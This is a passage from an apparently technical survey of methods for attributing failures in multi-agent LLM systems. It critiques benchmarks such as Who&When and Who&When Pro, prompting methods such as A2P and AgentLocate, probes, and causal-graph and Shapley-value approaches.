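In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared the human labels for 88 Who&When runs with the findings of Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude read each run in full without the label and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. This fault was at the labelled step in 40 runs, earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11.

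When the origin came before the labelled step, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. The rule of choosing the earliest decisive error favours Claude's answer if correcting the plan or list would have made the run succeed, and the label if a later agent would have made the same assumption anyway.

The 11 later origins cast more doubt on the labels. Wang and colleagues checked these cases by hand and found that, in most of them, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different, uncorrected fault led to the failure. These runs would still have failed without the labelled mistake, so it wasn't a decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

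Nobody has measured how well Claude's other records agree with a human reader's, and Claude rated its own confidence as high in only 38 of 95 cases. The comparison still helps in interpreting the 2026 scores. Claude was answering a slightly different question from the annotators, and its answers would score 45% as predictions of their labels. The trained encoder scores 42% over all of Who&When. The samples differ, but the scores are close enough that it is hard to say how much of the gap to 100% comes from the methods' mistakes and how much from differences over what counts as the origin of a failure.

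Some failures also have more than one origin. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, seven of them from another collection, and in 34 they recorded a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. A benchmark with one label per run counts the second fault as a wrong answer. If failures generally have several plausible attributions, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues, a fair test would have to accept several answers. Accepting answers within a few steps of the label would not solve this, because the other defensible answer may be a different agent's action much later in the run.

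### Runs that no agent finished

Wang and colleagues' most concrete finding came from a text search of all 184 logs, which involved no annotators. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the Orchestrator, which ended the agents' work. In 25 of these runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators who labeled the logs blamed an agent other than the Orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs, mostly the WebSurfer.

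Those labels could still be right. Perhaps a better search by the WebSurfer would have let the system answer before the filter intervened. But if the filter would have stopped the run anyway, correcting the WebSurfer would not have prevented the failure, and no agent made a decisive error. Only a new run with the corrected search could show which is true.

This also weakens one of the more encouraging results from 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that, although their three prompts did poorly on single runs, all three agreed with the labels that the WebSurfer was the agent most often at fault across the Magentic-One runs. They suggested that developers could rely on such totals more than on individual verdicts. But agreeing with the labels does not establish what caused the failures. A developer who followed the totals might spend weeks on the browser agent while the content filter was ending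 nearly half of the runs.

### Fuller logs

A method may also fail because the log lacks information it needs. TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, addresses this with fuller logs. As *ReCast* describes it, each action is recorded with the input the agent received, the model's output and the related tool calls. The benchmark also includes each agent's configuration and an environment for rerunning the system. In the price example, these logs would show whether the page's date ever reached the checker. A plain list of messages might not, and without that information nobody could tell whether the checker ignored the date or never saw it.

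*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites TraceElephant as evidence that full logs and reproducible environments improve attribution. *ReCast* reports mixed scores. The trained encoder found the labelled step in 35.7% of TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs and 27.0% of its Magentic-One runs, compared with 45.4% and 33.3% on Who&When, but two other trained methods did somewhat better on TraceElephant. The two benchmarks contain different runs, so the comparison can't measure how much the extra information helps. Measuring that requires scoring the same method on the same runs with and without the information.

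The TraceElephant results suggest that attribution could at least give developers a useful shortlist of steps to check. On the CaptainAgent runs, the labelled step was among the encoder's five highest-ranked steps 78% of the time. The figure for MASPrism, which needs no training, was 75%, although its top-ranked step was correct only 19% of the time. Runs in the two groups average about 25 steps, so a shortlist of five would spare a developer most of the reading even when the top suggestion is wrong.

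### Always naming the last step

A method can score well without analyzing the run if the labels tend to fall in the same place. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a collection of failed runs by a single customer-service agent working for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. A rule that always picks the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases.

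A labelling convention caused this. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable, for instance by passing the customer to a human. No action had ruined the task, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the run.

To separate these failures from ones with a real turning point, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agent's changes to the company's database and looked for the earliest one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a change, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

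The other 89% may still contain a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The database test checks whether a perfect agent could still complete the task, whereas Zhang and colleagues ask whether correcting one action would bring success. Correcting the decision to give up might well do so. The share of steps counted as "decisive" therefore depends heavily on the definition.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the gain over the best rule that ignores content:

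$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\mathrm{pos}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(f)$ is the accuracy of method $f$, and $A_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. One chooses the best rule on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and averages over many random splits, so that the rule is never chosen and scored on the same runs. If always naming the last step is right 70% of the time, a method with 72% accuracy has a gain of 2 points. Naagarajan and Streif applied this correction to 14 subsets of five benchmarks. The methods they tested had no gain on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other subsets.

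The range of 67% to 96% appears to describe the customer-service runs, where the convention puts the label near the end, although Canale and Soulis cite it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. Who&When has no such convention, because its annotators had to choose an actual mistake. In the Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error originated a median of 18 steps before the visible failure, so the last step would be an unlikely choice for most of them. Choosing the last step also failed on Canale and Soulis's own benchmark, which scores a proposed correction by replaying the run. Forcing one model to correct the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

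### Planting an error in a successful run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to any label that comes from reading a finished log. They argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Researchers who plant an error avoid this problem because they create the cause themselves.

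The largest collection of planted errors described here is Who&When Pro, which Liu and colleagues published in 2026. They made each label in four steps:

1. Take a run that succeeded and replay its recorded actions up to a chosen step.
2. Put an action with one controlled error in place of the next action.
3. Continue the run from there.
4. If the run now fails, keep it and label the altered step as the decisive error. If it still succeeds, discard it.

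The resulting dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks. Each run has a known faulty agent, a known faulty step and one of 18 error types, including perception, planning and verification errors. Some tasks involve images or video, and some runs have only one agent.

A label made this way has better support than a reader's opinion, since the same state led to success with the original action and to failure with the altered one. But if agents sample new actions after the altered step, the two outcomes may differ by chance. Suppose the writer in the price example misquotes the price in one run out of five, and we plant a harmless spelling mistake in the searcher's message. The run then fails 20% of the time because of the writer, but the fourth step keeps those failures and labels the searcher as the cause. Repeating the run several times with the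 original action would show that the label is wrong, because those runs would fail just as often.

Planted labels can also conflict with the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error. In about 23% of successful price runs, the searcher returns an outdated price and the checker replaces it. If we plant a skipped check at step 2 of such a run, the run fails and the planted label is the checker. But the log is identical to that of the original failed run, where the label under the earliest-step rule is the searcher. Correcting either agent would have fixed the answer, yet only the checker would count as correct in a benchmark with planted errors, and only the searcher in one that follows the earliest-step rule.

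Aegis, an earlier collection by Kong and colleagues (2025), also contains planted errors, but its pipeline regenerates the whole run instead of replaying the first part. This is simpler because the system doesn't have to be restored to the middle of a run. However, Who&When Pro argues, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp report, that the steps before the planted error may drift away from the successful original. In the price example, a regenerated searcher returns an outdated price 30% of the time. If we planted an error only in the checker, some runs would also contain an earlier mistake that we didn't know about. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the argument includes no measured rate of drift, so we don't know how many of Aegis's labels are affected. They also note that Who&When Pro doesn't report measuring how faithfully its own replays restore the original state.

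### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

*ReCast* tested the same methods on natural and planted errors. The planted ones were 1,251 text-only runs from Who&When Pro. Step-level accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Who&When, CaptainAgent runs | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4 | 25.7 |
| All at once, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4 | 33.3 |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0 | 63.6 |
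| MASPrism | 33.9 | 10.9 |
| Trained encoder | 45.4 | 91.4 |

Some of the difference comes from length. The text runs in Who&When Pro average 5.9 steps, and its programming runs have three, so a random guess on a programming run is right a third of the time. To adjust for this, we can rescale each score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect record gets 100. GPT-5.6 Luna then scores 13 on natural errors and 10 on planted ones when it reads the whole run at once. When it goes step by step, it scores 19 on natural errors and 51 on planted ones. The other two models show the same pattern, so planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones, but only for a judge that goes step by step.

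The way the errors were made probably explains this. The step-by-step prompt stops at the first mistake it detects. In a planted run, everything before the altered step comes from a run that succeeded, so the first detectable mistake is likely to be the planted one. A natural failure may contain several earlier mistakes that did no harm, and the prompt stops at the first of those instead.

MASPrism's results differ even more between natural and planted errors. It looks for steps to which a language model assigns low probability, then uses the model's attention to trace them back to a possible source. On natural errors it does twice as well as chance and slightly better than either prompt does with GPT-5.6 Luna, but on planted errors it does less than half as well as chance. A developer using Who&When Pro to choose between MASPrism and the step-by-step prompt would be confident in the choice,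 but the results on Who&When give it little support.

The encoder's 91% is also hard to interpret. It reached that score after training on about 5,000 other planted runs, whereas it scored 45% after training on natural failures with mostly LLM-voted labels. An altered action may differ from its surroundings in ways unrelated to the error, such as its wording, and a trained network could learn to detect the alteration rather than the error. Training on planted errors and testing on natural ones would check this, but *ReCast* used separate training data for the two benchmarks.

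There is some indirect evidence that planted errors are useful for training. AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on them, finds 37.3% of the labelled steps in Who&When's CaptainAgent runs and 20.7% in its Magentic-One runs, according to figures quoted in *ReCast*. The much newer GPT-5.6 Luna does somewhat worse with either prompt. But AgenTracer was also trained on failures that its developers labelled by replaying them with corrections, so the planted errors may account for only part of its performance.

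## Abduct-Act-Predict: counterfactual reasoning in a single prompt

The experts who labelled Who&When had to guess whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues (2025) have a language model write out that guess. Their method, A2P, gives the model the log of a failed run and tells it to reason through Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction in one reply. They argue that earlier prompts did badly because they had the model look for the step that seems wrong, rather than the single correction that would have turned failure into success.

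### How the prompt works

A2P extends the prompt that shows the model the whole log at once. It works as follows:

1. Before the model sees the log, software puts a step number and the agent's name in front of every entry.
2. The model picks a suspect action and proposes a hidden reason for it, such as a gap in the agent's knowledge, a false assumption or a misreading of the question (abduction).
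3. It states the smallest concrete change that would have made the action correct (action).
4. It imagines the next three to five turns after that change and judges whether the task would then have succeeded (prediction).
5. It does the same for each error it considers, and answers with the earliest step whose correction it expects to succeed.

For the price run, the model might reply as follows. At step 1, the searcher returned an outdated price, perhaps because it assumed the page was current. It should have opened the shop's own page and reported the price there. The checker would then have passed on a current price without checking it, and the writer would have put it in the answer, so this correction succeeds. At step 2, the checker skipped its check, perhaps because it assumed the searcher had already confirmed the date. If it had looked up the date and replaced the price, the answer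 would also have been right. The writer made no mistake. The model therefore names the searcher at step 1, as the earliest-step rule requires.

The model writes all of this as text, without re-running any agent or search, and nobody compares the imagined turns with what the system would have done. A reader of the reply can verify only that the argument is plausible, though West and colleagues call the method "verifiable". If the shop's own page also showed last year's price, a real re-run with the correction at step 1 could fail, but the model would still predict success because the page's contents aren't in the log.

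### What the model's prose replaces

West and colleagues describe a run with the structural equation $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \epsilon_t)$. The next state depends on the current state $s_t$, the agent's action $a_t$ and an unobserved factor $\epsilon_t$. With $Z = 1$ for failure, as before, they write the three steps as

$$\text{Abduction:}\quad \epsilon_t \leftarrow \arg\max_{\epsilon} P(\epsilon \mid s_{0:t}, a_t, Z(\tau) = 1)$$
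$$\text{Action:}\quad do(a_t \leftarrow a_t^*)$$
$$\text{Prediction:}\quad Z(\tau^*) = g(s_0, \ldots, s_t, s^*_{t+1}, \ldots), \qquad s^*_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t^*, \epsilon_t)$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the corrected action, $\tau^*$ is the run that follows from it, and $g$ labels a complete run as a success or failure. The model does not compute any of these quantities.

In the abduction step, the formula selects the most probable value of the unobserved factor, given the history, the action and the failure. The model instead writes a sentence, such as "the checker assumed that the searcher had confirmed the date". Even an exact calculation would lose information, because the formula keeps only the most likely explanation, whereas Pearl's procedure keeps the whole distribution. For the price run, where we knew only that it had succeeded, Pearl's procedure gave a 23% chance of failure if the checker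 had skipped its check. The most likely explanation of that success is that the searcher found a current price, and under this explanation alone the chance of failure would be zero.

The formula's $\epsilon_t$ also differs from the hidden reason that the model writes down. $\epsilon_t$ affects what happens after the action, while the written reason explains why the agent chose the action. Once the correction replaces the action, that reason often stops mattering. In the price run, the model could give any number of reasons for the checker's lapse and reach the same verdict. The reason does matter when it limits what the agent could have done. If the checker had no tool for opening the page, "check the date" was never a feasible correction.

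For the second formula, the model supplies $a_t^*$ by writing what the agent should have done. The prompt specifies a minimal change, but the model itself judges what counts as minimal.

In the prediction formula, $f$ stands for everything that produces the next state, including the other agents, their tools and the web. The model replaces $f$ with three to five imagined turns and a verdict. That may cover the rest of a CaptainAgent run, which has 5 to 10 steps. But in the Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error began a median of 18 steps before the visible failure, so the imagined turns would usually end long before the outcome. The imagined turns also show only one way the run could have continued. If the writer misquotes prices in one run out of five, repeated replays would eventually reveal it, but a model predicting the next few turns is unlikely to include such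 a mistake.

### Step numbers and the baselines

West and colleagues tested A2P on Who&When with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and re-ran the three prompts of Zhang and colleagues with the same model. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Agent, 126 CaptainAgent runs | Step, 126 CaptainAgent runs | Agent, 58 Magentic-One runs | Step, 58 Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
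| A2P | 65.40 | 47.46 | 58.62 | 29.31 |
| All at once | 63.49 | 16.67 | 27.59 | 12.07 |
| Step by step | 49.21 | 27.78 | 53.45 | 18.97 |
| Binary search | 46.83 | 28.57 | 44.83 | 13.79 |

These are large gains for a method that adds only about 25% to the processing time. Oddly, though, on the CaptainAgent runs A2P nearly tripled the all-at-once prompt's step accuracy but raised agent accuracy by less than two points.

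In an ablation, the researchers removed the step numbers from the log. A2P's step-level accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 47.46% to 17.78%, while its agent-level accuracy barely changed, from 65.40% to 64.29%. The model seems to have found much the same mistakes in both cases but reported the wrong step number when it had to count the steps itself.

So it matters a great deal whether the baselines had step numbers. The all-at-once baseline probably did not. *Who Broke the System?* prints an all-at-once prompt, used for the same method, that gives the conversation as a plain list and tells the model to work out the step number, counting the first entry as 0. The code repository for the method, ResearAI's *A2P*, lists step numbering as a part of A2P and runs the baseline with A2P switched off. If the baseline indeed had no numbers, the step-level accuracies on the CaptainAgent runs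 are:

| Prompt | Without step numbers | With step numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 16.67% | not reported |
| A2P | 17.78% | 47.46% |

On logs without numbers, the causal instructions add about one percentage point, or one to two runs out of 126. How much they add on numbered logs depends on how a plain prompt would score there, which West and colleagues don't report, although the experiment would be easy to run. If the plain prompt scored 40%, most of A2P's gain would come from saving the model some counting. If it stayed near 17%, the gain would come from the causal reasoning, which would still need the numbers to work.

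The comparison with the step-by-step prompt is a fairer test of A2P. The version of that prompt printed in *Who Broke the System?* includes the number of the step under review, so the model doesn't have to count steps. If West and colleagues' baseline did too, counting can't explain why A2P beat it by 20 points on the CaptainAgent runs. But the prompts also differ in that only A2P lets the model read the whole log before answering. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that attribution depends on how the log is represented and traversed, as well as on the model that reads it.

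### Two scores for the same design

West and colleagues also removed abduction and prediction, one at a time, leaving the step numbers in place. The step-level accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Version of A2P | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.46 | 29.31 |
| Without abduction | 41.11 | 20.69 |
| Without prediction | 40.32 | 17.24 |

Removing either one lowers the score by 6 to 12 points, so both seem to help. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, however, the drops are only five and seven runs.

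Another of their tests makes even those losses uncertain. West and colleagues added three formal criteria for a cause to the prompt: the error must precede the failure, be necessary for it and be sufficient for it. With the criteria, A2P scored 46.35% on the CaptainAgent runs and 20.34% on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 43.81% and 23.10% without them. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.126 and 0.148), so they left the criteria out.

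The version without the criteria is therefore the final design, which scores 47.46% and 29.31% in the main results. On the Magentic-One runs, 29.31% is more than six points above the other score for this version, 23.10%. The higher score is exactly 17 runs out of 58, which would fit a single pass through the data, while the lower one fits an average over five passes. If we take the lower scores as the full version's, removing abduction lowers the score by 2 to 3 points and removing prediction lowers it by 3 to 6. A2P would still be ahead of all three baselines on both kinds of run, but the evidence that its separate parts help would be weak.

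In a further test, the model was more accurate when it could choose to imagine three to five turns than when it had to imagine any fixed number.

How the research was done is another reason to want an outside check. The first version of the paper, dated 12 September 2025, names five authors, all at Westlake University. The second version, posted eleven days later, adds a sixth person, Zhiyuan Ning. Its byline also lists DeepScientist, an automated research system, and the paper states that an AI system did about 95% of the work. The repository's citation entry for A2P mistakenly uses the identifier of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The wrong identifier is harmless and AI involvement doesn't make a result wrong, but it is hard to tell which numbers a person has checked, and a careful reader would have wanted the two scores explained.

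### A re-test on six models

*DCFA* includes such a check, by researchers who were comparing A2P with a method of their own. They ran it on Who&When with six models, none of them gpt-oss-120b. The step-level accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | All at once, CaptainAgent runs | A2P, CaptainAgent runs | All at once, Magentic-One runs | A2P, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.90 | 12.70 | 1.72 | 8.62 |
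| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 22.22 | 19.84 | 5.17 | 6.90 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.37 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 16.67 | 15.87 | 3.45 | 6.90 |
| GPT-5 | 15.87 | 15.87 | 3.45 | 13.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.98 | 32.54 | 5.17 | 10.34 |
| Average | 20.77 | 21.03 | 3.74 | 8.33 |

A2P's advantage disappears on the CaptainAgent runs. On the Magentic-One runs, it beats the all-at-once prompt with five of the six models, but its average of 8.33% is far below 29.31% and also below the step-by-step prompt's average of 13.46%. Repeating the experiment three times with DeepSeek-R1-671B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little, so chance variation between replies doesn't explain the result.

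The most likely explanation is again the step numbers. *DCFA* states that the baselines used the prompts from their original papers and code, but also that all of them went through identical preprocessing. A2P adds the step numbers during preprocessing. If the shared version left them out, A2P should score about the same as the all-at-once prompt on the CaptainAgent runs, and it did. If the shared version included them, the re-test is much stronger evidence against A2P, because its main result would then fail to carry over to six other models, several of them strong for 2025. *DCFA* doesn't make clear which happened, and in either case nobody has independently reproduced the 47.46% result.

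### AgentLocate: asking for second opinions

A2P relies on one reply from one model. AgentLocate, the method in *Who Broke the System?* (by Xia, Gao and colleagues), adds reviewers. An LLM judge first names the agent and step whose correction it believes would have reversed the failure. As with A2P, the judge only reasons about the correction and never carries it out. Three evaluators then read a numbered log together with the judge's answer. They are the same model as the judge with differently worded prompts: one neutral, one terse, and one that asks for evidence before a verdict. Evaluator $h$ gives its own agent $i_h$ and step $t_h$, a reason, and a confidence $c_h$ between 0 and 1. The support for each candidate is the total confidence of the evaluators who chose it:

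$$A(i,t) = \sum_{h} c_h\,\mathbf{1}\{(i_h, t_h) = (i,t)\}$$

Suppose two evaluators blame the searcher in the price run, with confidence 0.6 and 0.5, and the third blames the checker with confidence 0.9. The searcher gets the blame because its scores add up to 1.1, against 0.9 for the checker.

AgentLocate collects the judge's answers, the evaluators' comments and the votes on a set of training failures, and fine-tunes the judge on them, adjusting its weights to produce better answers. The fine-tuned judge then processes new logs without the evaluators or a vote.

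When Qwen2.5-7B judged each log all at once, AgentLocate found 38.1% of the labelled steps in CaptainAgent runs, compared with 19.1% for the plain prompt. With GPT-4o, the figures were 31.0% and 11.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, both methods found 23.8% of the steps. The percentages imply a test set of 42 CaptainAgent runs, so the gain for Qwen is eight runs. *Who Broke the System?* doesn't compare AgentLocate with A2P.

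It is unclear whether the reviewers improve the counterfactual reasoning itself, since three prompts to one model can all make the same mistake and the method doesn't re-run the task to check their answers. Agent-level accuracy rose from 35.7% with one evaluator to 69.1% with three, but didn't improve consistently with five or seven. That is a large gain from adding two prompts to the same model, and it may partly reflect how unstable fine-tuning is on so few examples. Xia and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on the human labels alone worked less well than their full method, and suggest that the judge learns less from a bare label than from a label with reasons. That may be right, but the result is odd because the test scores agreement with human labels, and with 42 test cases it could easily be noise.

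The paper's analysis of wrong answers is more useful for debugging a system. When the compared methods blamed the wrong agent, it was most often the agent that verifies results in CaptainAgent runs and the WebSurfer in Magentic-One runs. Earlier errors tend to show up in these agents' work, so a judge may mistake the symptom for the cause. But these agents are also among the most frequent true sources of failure, so a judge that had only learned which agents usually fail would blame them wrongly in the same way.

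### Whether models encode the step they fail to name

A2P and AgentLocate assume that a model can find the responsible step with help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues, tests this assumption by examining the internals of seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Their main tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The model processes the log once, without answering any question. At the last token of each step, the researchers record the activity $x$ and rescale it to $\hat{x}$. The probe gives the step a score

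$$s(x) = w^\top \hat{x} + b$$

and learns $w$ and $b$ from runs with human labels, so that the labelled step scores higher than the others. On a new run, the highest-scoring step is the prediction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found 47.6% of the labelled steps in CaptainAgent runs, while the best of three prompts found 14.3%. Over all seven models, probes scored 37% to 48% and the best prompts 11% to 24%. On Magentic-One runs, the ranges were 18% to 29% for probes and 4% to 18% for prompts. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

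"Knows" may overstate what a probe detects. The probe was trained on labels from the same benchmark and the prompted model was not, so part of the gap between them may come from what the probe learned about the labels. Internal activity also carries information about a step's position in the log. If labelled errors tend to fall early or late in these short runs, a probe could use position to find them without detecting any error. Comparing the probe with a position-only rule, of the kind Naagarajan and Streif propose, would show how much position contributes, but Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison.

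The researchers tested whether the information can improve the model's answers, using an intervention called grafting. An attention head is a component of the model that weights earlier text when computing what comes next. Using labelled training runs, the researchers chose up to five heads whose attention most often fell on the labelled step, and up to five others that contributed most to the step number the model wrote. On a new run, the intervention picks a step by a vote among the first group of heads, then adds a signal for that step's number to the second group. This raised step-level accuracy above the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of run. Qwen2.5-7B went from 14.3% to 30.2% on CaptainAgent runs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on Magentic-One runs.

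Grafting needs no labels for the run it diagnoses, but choosing the heads required labels. A head that always attends to the same part of the log would still be selected if enough of the labelled errors were in that part. Some heads do point to the labelled step more often than the model's answer does, but the results don't yet show that those heads respond to the error itself.

Much larger models can name the step that caused a failure about as often as these probes find it. With what appears to be the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 52.4% of the CaptainAgent runs in the same study, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were each right on 50.8%. On Magentic-One runs, the five recent commercial models scored between 25.0% and 39.3%, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. The test sets were small, apparently 63 and 28 runs. The Magentic-One runs may also have been easier than usual,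 since their reported average length was 29 steps, compared with 52 for the full collection in *DCFA*. Zheng and colleagues reached these models through Cursor's agent software, which may have added its own instructions. Even so, an ordinary prompt in 2026 can match the scores that A2P reported with an elaborate one in 2025. Whether A2P's instructions would improve the newer models' scores is untested.

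## Causal graphs and Shapley values computed from logs

With a prompt such as A2P, a language model has to work out which earlier messages each step relied on. Other methods first turn the log into a graph, with an edge wherever one step passed information to another. *GraphTracer* (2025) argues that relying on time order alone confuses where a failure appears with what caused it, because an agent that combines several sources may display an error that came from only one of them.

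*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a graph with structural equations, Shapley values and causal discovery (inferring a causal graph from statistical patterns in data). Its framework chooses an agent, then looks for the mistaken step among that agent's actions. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) groups the framework with research that recovers causal relationships from logs, but several of the framework's formulas don't support that description.

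### Reversed edges

Ma and colleagues start with a data dependency graph. Each node $v_i$ is a step with its agent and context, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first one's output is part of the second one's input:

$$E_{\text{data}} = \{(v_i, v_j) \mid \text{output}(v_i) \subseteq \text{input}(v_j)\}$$

They then reverse every edge to get what they call the performance causal graph:

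$$E_{\text{causal}} = \{(v_j, v_i) \mid (v_i, v_j) \in E_{\text{data}}\}$$

They call this reversal of the edges "performance causal inversion" and justify it with an example in which agent A collects data and agent B analyses it. If A supplies bad data, B's analysis fails, so A's defect causes B's failure. But causation then runs from A to B, the same direction as the information, so the example supports the original edges rather than the reversed ones.

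In the price run, the data edges go from the searcher to the checker to the writer. After the reversal, the writer influences the checker and the checker influences the searcher. In a structural causal model, changing a variable affects only the variables downstream of it. The reversed graph therefore implies that correcting the searcher's price would leave the answer wrong, and that correcting the writer could change a search that had finished two steps earlier.

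The reversed edges make sense as a search order because following them from the failure leads to its possible sources, but an algorithm can find the same sources by walking backwards along the original edges. Reversal would also suit a graph whose edges follow requests. When an orchestrator asks a searcher for a price, the request goes to the searcher and the effect of a bad search comes back. But Ma and colleagues' edges already follow the information. Perhaps their software uses the reversed graph only for tracing, which could explain why reversal helped in their tests, but the reversed graph would still be wrong for the structural equations they build on it.

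### A Shapley value inside a structural equation

The performance $X_j$ of node $j$ follows the equation

$$X_j := f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j, N_j)\cdot\exp(\alpha\,\hat\phi_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_j$ stands for the node's parents in the graph, $N_j$ for the agent's own ability, $\hat\phi_j$ for its estimated Shapley value and $\alpha$ for a constant. Ma and colleagues say that $f_j$ depends on the quality of the input from the parents. That fits the original graph but not the reversed one, where a node's parents are the steps that used its output.

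The exponential factor makes the calculation circular. Computing a Shapley value requires the payoff of each coalition, which depends on how well the agents perform, and here their performance depends on the Shapley value. One could look for values that satisfy both dependencies, but Ma and colleagues don't describe such a calculation. They estimate the Shapley values by random sampling and don't specify the payoff.

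Computing $\hat\phi_j$ separately and holding it fixed would remove the circularity, but the factor would then be a positive constant that we could absorb into $f_j$. They want the factor to make an important agent's fluctuations matter more to the system. It does enlarge the fluctuations, but it also raises the agent's performance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\hat\phi_j = 0.5$, the factor is 1.65, so a performance of 0.6 becomes 0.99. An important agent would then appear to perform better than an unimportant one that did the same work.

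To choose the responsible agent, the framework computes a bottleneck score:

$$\mathrm{BS}_j = \hat\phi_j \times (Y_j^{\text{cf}} - Y^{\text{original}}) \times I$$

$Y^{\text{original}}$ is the outcome of the failed run, and $Y_j^{\text{cf}}$ is the simulated outcome if agent $j$ had performed normally. The indicator $I$ apparently equals 1 if the simulated outcome reaches a threshold for success, and 0 otherwise.

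Let the payoff of a coalition be 1 if the task succeeds when only the agents in it perform normally. In the price run, correcting either the searcher or the checker is enough, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and an improvement of 1, and they tie. In the delivery example, where two searchers each made an error that spoiled the total, each again has a Shapley value of 1/2, which divides the responsibility correctly. But correcting only one of them leaves the total wrong, so each has an improvement of 0, and multiplying the Shapley values by it gives both searchers a score of 0.

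A more standard way to combine causal order with Shapley values is to average only over the orders in which causes enter before their effects. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) cites a finding that these asymmetric Shapley values give counter-intuitive attributions outside a restricted class of models. In the price run, for example, suppose the searcher always enters before the checker. If entering means performing normally, the searcher gets all the credit for the repair, because the checker has nothing left to fix. If entering means making the recorded mistake, the checker gets all the blame, because the searcher's mistake does no harm until the checker also makes its own. Ordinary Shapley values split the credit or blame equally between the two agents in both cases.

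### From features to a ranking of steps

To find the step, Ma and colleagues use an algorithm they call CDC-MAS, which has four stages:

1. **Features.** The algorithm describes each step by its technical complexity, its interaction with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its content, and joins these into one list. A neural network also condenses the task, the configuration and the dynamics of the run into a context vector $C_{\text{MAS}}$.
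2. **Independence tests.** The algorithm tests whether variables still carry information about each other once $C_{\text{MAS}}$ is known, and links those that do.
3. **Edge orientation.** It turns the links into arrows, using $C_{\text{MAS}}$ as a stand-in for common causes.
4. **Effect ranking.** It estimates how much each step affects the failure and ranks the steps accordingly.

The core of the ranking is a sum over all causal paths that start at step $i$:

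$$\sum_{\text{path from } i}\ \prod_{e \in \text{path}} \text{LocalEffect}(e)$$

Each local effect is a coefficient from a linear regression. The effects along each path from a step to the outcome are multiplied, and the products are summed. Adjusting this sum for context gives the step's average causal effect, $\mathrm{ACE}_i$. For example, if a step affects the outcome through one path of two edges with effects 0.5 and 0.8, and also directly with effect 0.2, the sum before the adjustment is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6.

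This works for linear systems, but in the price run the failure requires two mistakes. A linear regression over many runs gives each mistake a coefficient of 0.3, because a skipped check spoils the answer only in the 30% of runs where the searcher also erred. In the failed run, the searcher did err, so doing the check would have prevented the failure. Attribution requires the skipped check's effect in that run, but the regression estimates its average effect across runs.

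The framework then simulates the best possible action at each candidate step $k$ and combines three quantities into a final score:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_k = x_k^{\text{optimal}})] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_k = x_k^{\text{observed}}]$$
$$\text{FinalScore}_k = \omega_1\,\mathrm{ACE}_k + \omega_2\,\Delta_k + \omega_3\,\text{Confidence}_k$$

The context vector addresses the problem that hard tasks make several agents err together. If it captures difficulty, the algorithm can compare equally hard tasks. But difficulty still distorts $\Delta_k$, because the formula subtracts an observed average from the result of an intervention. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the answer was wrong in 43% of the runs in which the checker skipped its check, but in only 30% when the checker was forced to skip. A completed check always gives a right answer, so the formula credits the check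 with an improvement of 43 percentage points, while comparing two interventions gives 30. The other 13 points come from the difficulty of the tasks.

Adding the confidence term also seems unwise, because a step could then gain points for a confident estimate that it had no effect.

### What the consistency theorem assumes

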